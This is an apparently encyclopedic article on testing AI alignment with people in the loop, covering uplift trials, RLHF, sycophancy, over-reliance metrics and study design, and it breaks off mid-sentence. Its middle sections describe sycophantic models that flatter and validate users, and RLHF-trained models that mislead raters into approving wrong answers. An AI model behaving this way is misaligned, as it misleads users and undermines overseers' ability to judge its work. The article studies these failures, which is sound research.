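# Testing AI alignment with people in the loop: do assisted users reason more reliably than unassisted ones?

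## What is being tested, and why the person has to be included

Human-in-the-loop testing of AI alignment compares how well people reason with and without the help of an AI system. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend and in ways that serve them. Most alignment tests score the replies written by a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Human-in-the-loop tests instead score the answer a person reaches after reading those replies, because that answer can be much worse than the replies themselves.

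### A trial of medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK short descriptions of a medical problem. It asked them what they would do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and which conditions they suspected. Some participants discussed the case with one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group was "unassisted" only in that it had no chatbot. Its members used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

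When the researchers pasted the full description into the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. When participants talked to the models instead, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of the answers participants then wrote down included one. The control group did significantly better, and Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports its figure as more than 40%.

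Some of the loss happened because users didn't give the models all the facts. In 16 of 30 sampled transcripts, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant assigned a gallstones case who left out how bad the pain was, where it was and how often it came.

The rest of the loss happened after the model had replied. Judging by the figures, in at least roughly three in ten conversations the model named a relevant condition but the participant's answer included none. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Participants therefore had to pick the right one from a mixed list, and it would be unfair to blame their errors on carelessness. Of the conditions they picked, 38.7% were correct, barely better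 than the list. Two participants seem to have judged the model as they would a person, and one of them remarked that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

All three models date from 2024 and are long out of date. The Star reports that, according to OpenAI, current ChatGPT models ask follow-up questions roughly six times as often as the earlier version. That should help with the missing facts. But testing the model alone can't show whether people now choose better among the suggestions.

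The trial scores the person without the model (U), the model without the person (M) and the person with the model (A). The uplift, A − U, is the change in human performance that access to the AI causes, and it can be negative. M − A measures how much of the model's ability the pair failed to use. For naming conditions, M was very high and A was below U. For choosing the right level of care, M was 56.3%, while A was under 44.2% and did not differ significantly from U. Nobody could have predicted A from M or U.

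Each of these scores needs a reference answer that the scorers treat as correct. In the medical trial, three doctors revised every case until they all agreed on the right level of care, and four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions. Many questions people ask chatbots, such as whether to leave a job, have no reference answer that everyone would accept, which limits what these tests can cover.

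### What benchmarks score and what training rewards

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the replies. Alignment benchmarks test properties such as truthfulness, obedience to instructions, or which of two replies people prefer. Fixed prompts make a test easy to repeat and fair between models, but they leave out the user, who may forget to say where the pain is and has to decide what to believe. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) audited 16 benchmarks and found that none scores whether a reply helps the user check it.

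Testers who use a fixed prompt also assume that the person already knows what to ask. In *Position: Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*, Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) argue that people often work out their goals as they go, and that a polished early answer can anchor them before they have done so. The session then feels successful, even though the user has skipped the judgement the task required.

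People also shape the model itself through feedback during training. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each reply a score r. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the probability that people prefer reply y to reply y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Developers then adjust the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

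The raters' choices are the only part of this procedure that can reflect whether a reply is true. If raters sometimes prefer a reply because it agrees with them, or because it argues well for something false, the reward model learns to score agreement or rhetoric highly. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training then makes agreement with a user's false belief more common. In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr) and rescales, where r is the reply's reward and β sets how strongly training favours high-reward replies. If the possible replies to a false belief are divided into those that agree and those that correct it, agreement becomes more common exactly when the agreeing replies have the higher average value of e^(βr). When β is small, this reduces to having the higher average reward.

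As a hypothetical example, suppose a model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time before training, and every agreeing reply earns one point more than every correcting reply. With β = 1, training raises the rate of agreement to about 40%. A model that started at 1% would reach only about 2.7%. The damage therefore depends on both the biased reward and how often the model agreed before training.

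*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons in which raters chose between replies, taken from a dataset that the AI company Anthropic had collected for training. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which reply raters preferred. Raters also favoured truthful replies, and no single feature changed the probability that a reply was preferred by more than about six percentage points.

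Newer work suggests the preference is even weaker. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more often the preferred reply was the more validating one than the less validating one. The margin was 10.6 points in the Anthropic data and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries, and it was often largest where the user was right. These results count against the popular view that raters simply like flattery, but they don't rule out the mechanism. The formula depends on the gap in cases where the user is wrong, and in those cases the results vary by dataset. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two replies, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment.

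On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other changes. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the main signal that had been holding the behaviour in check. Offline tests had generally looked good, and the small number of users in a trial release seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway.

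The trial release was a test that included people, but it still missed the problem. It recorded ratings, preferences and patterns of use, which don't measure whether users came away believing something true.

### Sycophancy and automation bias

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues stress that agreeing with a user who is right is a correct answer, so a tester needs to know whether the user's claim is correct before counting agreement as a fault.

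Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for themselves. They may act on its wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. A sycophantic model makes this worse because it repeats the user's mistake, and the user takes the repetition as confirmation.

People also under-rely on AI, rejecting its advice when it is right. *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), a monograph written for the US intelligence community, describes both irrational avoidance of AI advice and irrational attraction to it. Passing over a correct diagnosis, as some participants in the medical trial did, looks more like under-reliance than blind trust, and a test that measured only over-reliance would have missed it.

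### The user and the judge

A person may use an AI system to get a right answer, and any harm from unreliable reasoning then falls on whoever acts on the conclusion. Science News describes two participants in the medical trial whose scenario was a bleed around the brain. One wrote of suddenly having the worst headache ever and received correct advice from GPT-4o to seek immediate help. The other wrote of a "terrible headache" and received advice about a possible migraine and rest in a dark room. A real patient who could not see that this advice was wrong might have died.

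A person can also be the judge, whose verdicts train the model or decide whether its work is good enough to use. A judge's mistakes affect more people because they enter the reward that shapes the model's behavior toward all its users.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an output is correct, whether a human rater judges it correct, and the training reward, which imitates the rater's judgment. Developers train the model to increase the reward, hoping that correctness will increase too. In the paper's experiment on questions about long passages, raters had three minutes per answer. After RLHF, they approved more answers, although the model was hardly more accurate. With a reward built for that task, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted as right rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

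The same person often both uses a model and rates its replies. A ChatGPT user who believes a false reply and gives it a thumbs-up in good faith may be teaching the next model to give similar false replies.

### Where the idea came from

The oldest source is human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, whose experiments with faulty automated aids long predate chatbots. Hood applies its main lesson to AI, arguing that managers should optimise the joint performance of person and system as well as the system's own error rate. He also found that participants who received fuller explanations said that they relied more on the AI's advice, but their decisions showed no such increase, which is why testers should watch what people do.

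Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) proposed an early framework for language models in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*. They argued that testers should record the whole interaction as well as the final output, the user's own experience as well as an outsider's assessment, and what people enjoy as well as what is good. In their quiz experiment, 342 crowd workers answered half of their questions with a model's help and half without, and were told not to use search engines. The most helpful model overall was the one a tester would have expected. But on nutrition questions, the model that was least accurate on its own gave users the best results. Although such reversals were in the minority, they show that ranking models by how they perform without users can mislead.

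Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, turned this into a proposal for safety testing. They argue that most evaluations examine one reply at a time, assume all users are alike, and don't measure how the model's output affects people. Such evaluations miss harm that builds up over a conversation, because each reply can look harmless by itself. A tester who finds manipulative language in a reply still doesn't know whether it changed a decision.

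They call an evaluation interactive if it follows an exchange over many turns or measures how contact with the model affects people over time. By this definition, a human panel that rates single replies is static, while an automated test can be interactive if its simulated user, a language model playing the person, adapts realistically. They ask testers to build scenarios around what users are trying to do, and to trace a causal path from the model's behaviour to a change in the person's beliefs, decisions, mood or dependence. How much live participation to use depends on the question, the cost and the risk to participants. They would also keep static tests. Once experiments with people have linked a behaviour to an effect, an inexpensive test for the behaviour can stand in for measuring the effect.

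Research on scalable oversight leads to the same kind of experiment, but starts from the person judging the AI's work. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better at a task than their supervisors. The usual hope is that AI can help people judge what they could not reliably judge alone. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) proposed studying this on tasks where specialists succeed but unaided non-specialists and current models both fail. Specialists can supply the reference answers, and the experiment then tests whether an unreliable assistant helps non-specialists get closer to them.

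### Good and bad results

In that experiment, participants who chatted with the unreliable model substantially outperformed both the model alone and their own unaided scores, so A exceeded both M and U. This is about the best result an assistant can achieve, because it means people used correct information from the model and rejected some of its errors.

A more modest success is for people to do better than before without spending too much extra time. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports such a result in legal work, where reviewers check whether a case meets the requirements for a ruling against a defendant who has not responded. Over 204 paired case reviews, an AI assistant improved their accuracy by 6.0% and cut the time per requirement by more than 25%.

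The plainest bad result is negative uplift, where assisted users do worse than unassisted ones, as with the conditions in the medical trial. It is worse if the users don't notice. In Lee and colleagues' crossword experiment, users found one model significantly more helpful than the rest, but it significantly raised their accuracy on only one of the five puzzles, and on another they did worse with it than without it.

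Averages can also hide a bad result. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and an unassisted person answers 70 correctly, with equal accuracy on the questions the model gets right and those it gets wrong. If the person copies all the model's answers, their score rises from 70 to 90, but on the ten questions the model gets wrong, it falls from seven to zero. This is probably worthwhile for a user who just needs to finish a quiz, but a judge whose job is to catch the model's errors would no longer catch any of them.

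## How studies compare assisted and unassisted reasoning

To tell whether an AI system made someone's answer worse, a tester needs to know what that person would have answered without it. Nobody can observe both answers under the same conditions, because a person who has answered once, with or without the AI, no longer comes to the question fresh. Study designs differ mainly in what they use in place of the answer they can't observe.

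### Random assignment to groups

Studies usually compare people who have the AI with other people who don't. Researchers assign people to the two groups at random, so that the groups differ only by chance at the start, and the gap between their average scores estimates the uplift, A − U. The medical trial worked this way. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) used the same design in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* to test whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. They gave 153 novices either language models or only the internet, and had them attempt basic laboratory tasks over eight weeks.

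The gap measures the effect of having access to the AI, whether or not people use it well. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, notes in a piece for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) that 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although pictures might have helped them work out why an experiment had failed. A company deciding whether to release a model may want this average over good and bad users, but it probably understates how much a practised user could gain from the AI.

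Random assignment also can't show which individuals the AI misled, since an assisted person who gets a question wrong might have got it wrong anyway. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* deals with this by comparing assisted and unassisted reviews of the same case. It counts over-reliance when an assisted reviewer followed a wrong recommendation on a point that unassisted review got right. By that count, reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes, and the gains from following good recommendations outweighed the losses from following bad ones. But if the two reviewers are different people, some of the counted cases will reflect only ordinary disagreement between them.

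The groups have to go through the same steps apart from using the AI, which is easy to get wrong. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Some first chatted with ChatGPT-5.5 and some with another person, while a control group chatted with no one. Both advised groups stated a provisional preference before chatting, but the control group made only a final decision. The paper found that neither kind of advice changed what people did with the money. The advice may have had no effect, but people who have already named an amount may also be less willing to change it.

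### Answering alone first

In an answer-first design, each person records an answer, then sees the AI's answer and may revise their own. The tester can then compare the same person's answers to the same question before and after seeing the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the informative cases into four outcomes.

| First answer | AI's answer | Person keeps the first answer | Person changes it |
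|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct reliance on the AI |

The table excludes cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement. The more often the two agree, the fewer questions the tester can use to measure reliance.

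*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) includes the person's own earlier prediction in its definition of reliance. Researchers can then calculate how well the person would have done by combining that prediction with the AI's in the best possible way, and compare the person's actual decisions with that benchmark.

Recording users' answers before they see the AI's also lets testers study who switches to the AI's answer. In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale before seeing the AI's prediction. In an exploratory analysis of the 206 trials where their first answer differed from the AI's, each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of switching by 0.58. So if someone at three points switched half the time, someone at four points would switch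 about 37% of the time.

One weakness of the design is that people see the question twice, and some would correct their own mistakes the second time without any help. Unless the study includes a group that answers twice without AI, testers will credit the AI with those corrections.

A more serious problem is that answering first changes how people use the AI. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the image, and eight had to make a provisional diagnosis before seeing it. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw the flag at once reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had answered first. Those who had answered first revised only 70 of their 10,560 assessments, and only about 5% of the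 ones that had initially disagreed with the AI.

The lower agreement had both a drawback and a benefit. On findings where experts seldom disagree, the answer-first group was less accurate when the AI was right (94% against 96%) and more accurate when it was wrong (66% against 62%). With so few radiologists, the four-point difference is well within the margin of error, but the pattern fits other work. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes earlier studies in which answering first reduced reliance on bad recommendations, and others in which experts who answered first made less use of an AI that was more accurate than they were. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reconsidering a finished judgement takes effort and that people dislike reversing themselves.

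Some designers make people answer before seeing the AI's advice because this curbs over-reliance. They make people wait 30 seconds for the advice, or show it only on request, for the same reason. Studies that use only the answer-first design therefore probably understate how far people follow an AI they consult straight away. This is why *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) also included a group that went directly to the AI.

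### Crossover and removal tests

In a crossover study, each person works with the AI for part of the time and without it for the rest. Researchers compare each person's results with and without the AI, so differences in ability between people largely cancel out. But people may do better in whichever condition comes second because they have had practice.

Suppose that the AI adds δ points to a person's score and that practice adds π points in the second session. People who begin without the AI will score δ + π points higher with it than without it, and people who begin with it will score δ − π points higher. If half the participants take each order, the practice effects cancel and the average difference is δ. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) describes a study in which five pairs of people did the same travel-planning task with a language model and with each other. Three pairs started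 with the model and two with each other, so a fifth of any practice effect would remain in the average difference.

Balancing the order doesn't correct for a lasting effect of the AI itself. Suppose working with the AI raises people's later unassisted scores by c points. Those who start with the AI then show a gain of δ − π − c, and the average gain across both orders falls to δ − c/2. If the AI leaves people worse at working alone, c is negative and the study overstates the AI's benefit.

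A removal test is meant to measure c. Participants work with the AI for a while and then take a test without it, alongside a comparison group that practised without AI. Without that group, researchers can't distinguish a loss of skill from tiredness or a harder test. They also have to choose whether to give both groups the same time or the same number of problems, because the assisted group will often finish more. People may do badly just after losing a tool because they haven't yet readjusted, so adding a second test some days later is more informative than relying on a single immediate one.

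### Changing only the model's behaviour

Researchers can also give two groups an AI and vary how it behaves. Both groups use the same interface and expect the same kind of help, so the model's behaviour is the likely cause of any difference in their answers. In an experiment from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the advisor argued for the correct answer on either all four introductory questions or only two. Participants learned the correct answer after each question, so their response to the advisor's next argument could show how much its record influenced them.

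The experiment also compared AI advisors with human ones, but assignment to these two groups was not fully random. The researchers moved anyone who had been waiting three minutes for a human partner into the AI group, and these people made up 66 of the 141 participants due to receive AI advice. They had logged on when few others were available and had just waited for a partner, though these differences may not matter much.

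It is hard to change only one thing about a language model. An instruction to stop agreeing with users may also make its replies colder or longer, and users may be reacting to the change in tone or length instead. A study without an unassisted group can rank two assistants, but it can't show whether either is better than no assistant.

### People, AI and both together

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that studies of whether AI helps people do harm need at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Without a score for the AI alone, a good assisted score might only mean that users passed on the AI's answer.

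Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as the assisted score divided by the unassisted score (A/U), so that they can compare tasks with different scoring scales. They measure synergy, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone, as A divided by the higher of U and the AI's own score, M. But a rise from 1% to 5% gives the same uplift ratio as a rise from 20% to 100%, and the ratio is infinite when no unassisted person succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the AI has given people a new ability, but in a small trial it could also mean that a few unassisted people were unlucky. It seems sensible to report the difference between A and U as well.

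The default-judgment study used a multiplier to measure how much of the AI's lead over unassisted reviewers carried over to reviewers assisted by the AI. The multiplier amounts to (A − U)/(M − U), where A is the performance of assisted reviewers, U that of unassisted reviewers, and M that of the AI alone. Zero means that assisted reviewers did no better than unassisted ones, and one means that they did as well as the AI. For most legal requirements, the multiplier was above one.

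Scoring the AI alone is easy when every question has a reference answer, but much harder when the person's decision determines whether anyone finds out the truth. For example, a judge who demands cash bail never learns whether the arrested person would have behaved well if released without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows how to compare the human, the human with AI and the AI alone from a single trial despite these missing outcomes. In Dane County, Wisconsin, an algorithm recommended either cash bail or release without payment, and the judge saw its recommendation in randomly selected cases.

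A release is a mistake if the person then misses a court date or commits a crime, and everyone can see those mistakes. Bail is a mistake if the person would have done neither, and nobody can see that. But the number of unnecessary bail decisions equals the number of people who would have behaved well if released, minus the well-behaved people whom the judge did release. Random assignment makes the first number the same with and without the algorithm, apart from chance, so it cancels when researchers subtract one error rate from the other:

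change in error rate = change in bad releases − change in good releases

Suppose that seeing the recommendations cuts bad releases from 20% of cases to 18%, and good releases from 50% to 47%. Unnecessary bail must then have risen by three points and the judge's overall error rate by one point, although the actual error rate remains unknown.

The method gives only a range for how well the algorithm performs alone. When the judge and the algorithm agree, both are right or both are wrong. When the algorithm recommended bail and the judge released the person, court records show who was right. The uncertainty comes from people the judge required to post bail although the algorithm recommended release, because we don't know how many of them would have behaved well if released. The algorithm was usually harsher than the judge in Dane County, so this group should be small.

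The judge went against the algorithm in just over 30% of cases. Seeing its recommendations raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points but didn't change the error rate. The algorithm alone did worse than the judge, recommending unnecessary bail more often. A study that measured only agreement would have found the increase, and readers might have mistaken it for an improvement.

The method assumes that the recommendation affects the arrested person only through the judge's decision, and that recommendations in earlier cases don't affect later ones. The second assumption seems less plausible, because a judge could learn what the algorithm tends to recommend and apply that when its recommendation is hidden. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked only at first arrests to make this assumption more plausible.

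### What the unassisted group may use

Any uplift figure depends on which tools the control group could use. If people score 75% with a new model, 72% with an older one, 68% with web search and 55% with no tools, the new model's uplift can correctly be reported as 3, 7 or 20 percentage points.

A control group with no tools shows how people do from memory and reasoning alone. This suits a study of whether AI weakens those abilities, but it overstates the AI's benefit on questions that people would normally look up. For this reason, Vaccaro and colleagues want the control group to have search engines and other common resources. However, people using search may now get AI help too, because many search engines place an AI-written answer above the links.

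An older model makes sense as the control when everyone already uses AI and the decision is about a new version. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group reached the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot gives no estimate of how either group would have done without AI.

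A matched interface gives unassisted users the same screens, time limits and steps as assisted users, but without the AI. It is the best control for testing whether the AI's content, rather than a prompt to slow down and think, changed people's answers. It is also the most artificial control, since few people at home work through a structured form without the AI.

### What practitioners say goes wrong

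For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run these trials about the problems they face in running them. The team, led from the research institute RAND, approached 53 practitioners and held the interviews in July and August 2025, for 30 to 70 minutes each. Two people independently coded every transcript. The interviewees discussed 16 studies, six of them about biology, and all but one of the studies randomly assigned people to have AI or not. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company. Interviews like these are a good way to learn what can go wrong in a trial, but they don't show how often it does or how much it changes the results.

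The paper sorts the problems by the kind of validity they threaten. Construct validity is whether a study measures what it is meant to measure. A poorly chosen control group or a task that covers only one route to a goal threatens it. One interviewee pointed out that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on others.

Models that change during a study also threaten construct validity. A practitioner preparing a cybersecurity experiment found that "the exact same model" had begun to refuse more requests, and the team could no longer access the earlier version. If an update reaches all participants at once, the comparison between groups can still be valid, but the study now measures the effect of a changing product. If the update reaches only some participants, it also damages internal validity, or whether the comparison isolates the effect of the AI. Developers could prevent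 this by guaranteeing researchers a fixed version, though it would soon be out of date. Righetti counted four new leading models launched during the biology trial.

It is much harder to keep a control group away from chatbots than from an experimental drug. If 30% of an "unassisted" group secretly uses an equally helpful AI, a true uplift of 10 points will be measured as 7, and any harm will be understated in the same proportion. Practitioners suggested monitoring participants, giving them laptops that block certain sites, and letting them admit to cheating at the end without losing their pay. Bonuses for correct answers make participants try harder but also give the control group a reason to cheat. Researchers also can't hide from participants that they are using AI, so some of the measured effect may come from what participants expect it to do for them.

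People's skill with AI varies and keeps growing. One interviewee thought that a complete novice might show little uplift today but succeed at the same task after six months of learning. If one group has more skilled users, the comparison is unfair. If the whole sample is more or less skilled than the people the study is meant to describe, the problem is external validity, or whether results carry over to other people, settings and times. Researchers can measure skill beforehand and divide each skill level evenly between the groups. They can also train everyone, but then the results may not apply to the untrained public.

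### People who refuse to work without AI

Every design with an unassisted condition needs people who are willing to work without assistance. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* how METR began to run out of them. In METR's experiments, experienced software developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. In the first experiment, with tools from early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In the second, which started in August 2025, significantly more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI.

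Of the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR (2026) that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Another finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. The missing tasks are probably the ones where AI helps most, which would make the experiment underestimate AI's usefulness. In the raw results, developers from the first study took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR believes that the true speed-up is larger but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also hurt recruitment.

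METR was measuring speed, but a study of reasoning could easily lose participants in the same way. People who refuse to work without AI are likely to include those who rely on it most, so a test for drift that loses them may underestimate it.

Each alternative METR considered has drawbacks. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but more developers would refuse to join and the results would be less precise. Shorter sessions with higher pay should improve compliance but would show less about everyday work. Giving everyone AI, as in the later pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6, avoids the refusals but leaves no unassisted group for comparison.

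### How many people a study needs

Suppose researchers expect 62% accuracy without AI and 67% with it. They want an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the study's "power") at the usual 5% significance level. A common rule of thumb for the number of independent judgements needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the average of the two accuracies and d is the difference between them. Here p is 0.645 and d is 0.05, so n is about 1,465.

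Answers from one person are not independent, because some people are better at the task than others. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike one person's answers are, from 0 (no more alike than answers from different people) to 1 (identical). With m questions per person, the required number of judgements is multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If each person answers 20 questions and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The study then needs about 4,250 judgements per group, or about 212 people, compared with 73 if answers were independent.

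Even with 40 questions per person, the study would need about 180 people per group, and asking more questions could not bring that below about 147. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 participants in total. That can be enough to detect a large effect, but not a five-point one in a design like this.

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety studies should aim for 95% power, because missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. In this example, that would take about 345 people per group. They also point out that finding "no significant difference" is not evidence of safety. Researchers who want to claim that an effect is negligible should say in advance how large an effect would matter, then test whether the data rule out an effect that large.

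Studies need more participants to compare correction rates (the share of questions the AI gets wrong that people still get right), because only the questions that the AI gets wrong count. If the AI is right 90% of the time, that leaves just two of each person's 20 questions. To compare two assistants whose users have correction rates of 62% and 67%, with the same ρ, researchers would need about 806 people per group instead of 212. They can reduce this number by including more questions that the AI gets wrong, but the AI then makes more mistakes than it does in ordinary use, and participants who notice may trust it less than they normally would.

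## Which measurements reveal drift

Drift occurs when using an AI measurably moves a person's answers or confidence away from what the evidence supports, or measurably weakens their ability to work without it. Answers, confidence and ability can change separately. Someone may copy a model's mistake but stay properly doubtful about it, get more answers right but become far too sure of them, or do excellent work with the AI but slowly lose the ability to do it alone.

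### Splitting accuracy by whether the model was right

To see whether people's answers are moving towards the model's errors, researchers sort the questions into model-right items, which the AI answers correctly by itself, and model-wrong items, which it doesn't. Let r be people's accuracy on model-right items and w their accuracy on model-wrong items, also called the correction rate. If M is the model's own accuracy, people's overall accuracy is

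M × r + (1 − M) × w

The sign of drift is a correction rate that is lower with the AI than without it on the same questions. A low correction rate alone is not enough, because questions that are hard for the model are often hard for people too, so w is usually below r even when nobody has seen the AI's answer.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) also measures these cases as shares of all items. The opportunity, (1 − M) × w, is the share that people get right and the model gets wrong. The risk, M × (1 − r), is the share that people get wrong and the model gets right. Someone who always knew whether to believe the people or the model would be more accurate than the better of the two, by the smaller of these shares.

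Their data show why the split matters. The model was right on 65.3% of items. Human accuracy, based on the most common answer among three raters, was 62.5% without assistance and 61.7% when raters saw three candidate answers from the model with short reasons. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the correction rate fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, and accuracy on items the model got right rose by 7.3 points. Per 1,000 items, the figures are as follows:

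| | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| People right, model right | 498 | 546 |
| People right, model wrong (opportunity) | 127 | 71 |
| People right in total | 625 | 617 |
| People wrong, model right (risk) | 155 | 107 |

The raters gained 48 correct answers where the model was right and lost 56 where it was wrong, so their total fell by only eight. But they now corrected 44% fewer of the model's errors.

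The assistance may not have caused all of this. The study's records don't establish that it assigned raters to the conditions at random. The assistant also had no web search, but the model did when the researchers scored it on two of the eight datasets. As a result, the raters sometimes saw worse answers than the ones used to sort the items.

### When help breaks even

If the two effects stayed the same size, a more accurate model would turn the small loss into a gain. Assistance adds 7.3 points on the share M of items and subtracts 16.1 points on the remaining share, so it breaks even when

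7.3 × M = 16.1 × (1 − M)

which gives M = 16.1 / 23.4, or about 69%. At 65.3%, the gain is worth 4.8 points and the loss 5.6, which is the observed fall of 0.8. With a model that was right 90% of the time, assistance would raise human accuracy by about five points, and people would still catch only 21% of its errors instead of 37%.

The effects would probably change in size with a better model, because its remaining errors may be harder to spot and people may check it less once they learn that it is usually right. The break-even point also depends on how the researchers aggregate the results. For individual raters, with all eight datasets weighted equally, Shi and colleagues report a gain of 10.7 points on model-right items and a loss of 12.6 on model-wrong ones, which puts the break-even point at about 54%.

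The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If approving a wrong answer from the model does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the break-even point rises from 69% to about 92%.

### Do people and the model make the same mistakes?

Another way to see the change is to measure how far human and model errors overlap. Excess joint error is the share of items that both get wrong, minus the share they would both get wrong if their errors were independent. It equals

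M × (1 − M) × (r − w)

so on a fixed set of items it depends only on the gap between people's accuracy on model-right and model-wrong items. In the example, the gap grows from about 40 points to 63, and excess joint error from 9.0% of items to 14.3%.

Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of human and model correctness gives a correlation, which rises from about 0.39 without assistance to 0.62 with it. For comparison, the correlation between the two AI models in the study was 0.60 on the held-out test items. The assisted raters' mistakes therefore overlapped with the model's about as much as a second AI model's did, which makes human review less useful as an independent check.

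### Over-reliance and under-reliance

If each question has two answers, the simplest measures of over-reliance (following the AI when it is wrong) and under-reliance (rejecting it when it is right) are 1 − w and 1 − r, respectively. With more than two answers, people can reject the AI's wrong answer and choose a different wrong one, so 1 − w overstates how often they followed it.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found competing definitions of over-reliance. If someone answers wrongly, sees the AI give the same wrong answer, and sticks with it, some studies call this over-reliance, while others exclude it because the AI didn't change the answer. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) compares the AI's advice with what the person would have answered alone, which seems the better standard for drift.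 By that standard, copying a wrong answer is harmful only if the person would have done better without the AI's advice.

In an answer-first design, researchers can count helpful revisions, which the earlier table lists as correct reliance on the AI, and harmful ones, which it lists as over-reliance. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) combines the four outcomes into two rates:

- relative AI reliance = helpful revisions / items where the person started wrong and the AI was right
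- relative self-reliance = right answers kept / items where the person started right and the AI was wrong

The rate of harmful revisions is one minus relative self-reliance. Researchers need to measure both helpful and harmful revisions, because someone who always switches to the AI's answer makes every helpful revision but scores zero on relative self-reliance. The switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which people adopt the AI's answer, combines the two kinds of revision, so it can't show whether switching helped. Under-reliance also gets less attention than it should. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance and only eight measured under-reliance.

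### When following the AI is rational

Someone who copies a wrong answer has not necessarily reasoned badly. A person who wants to be right should follow the AI whenever it is more likely to be right than they are, given everything they can see. If a question has two possible answers, the person is right with probability U, and their errors are independent of the model's, the probability that the model is right when the two disagree is

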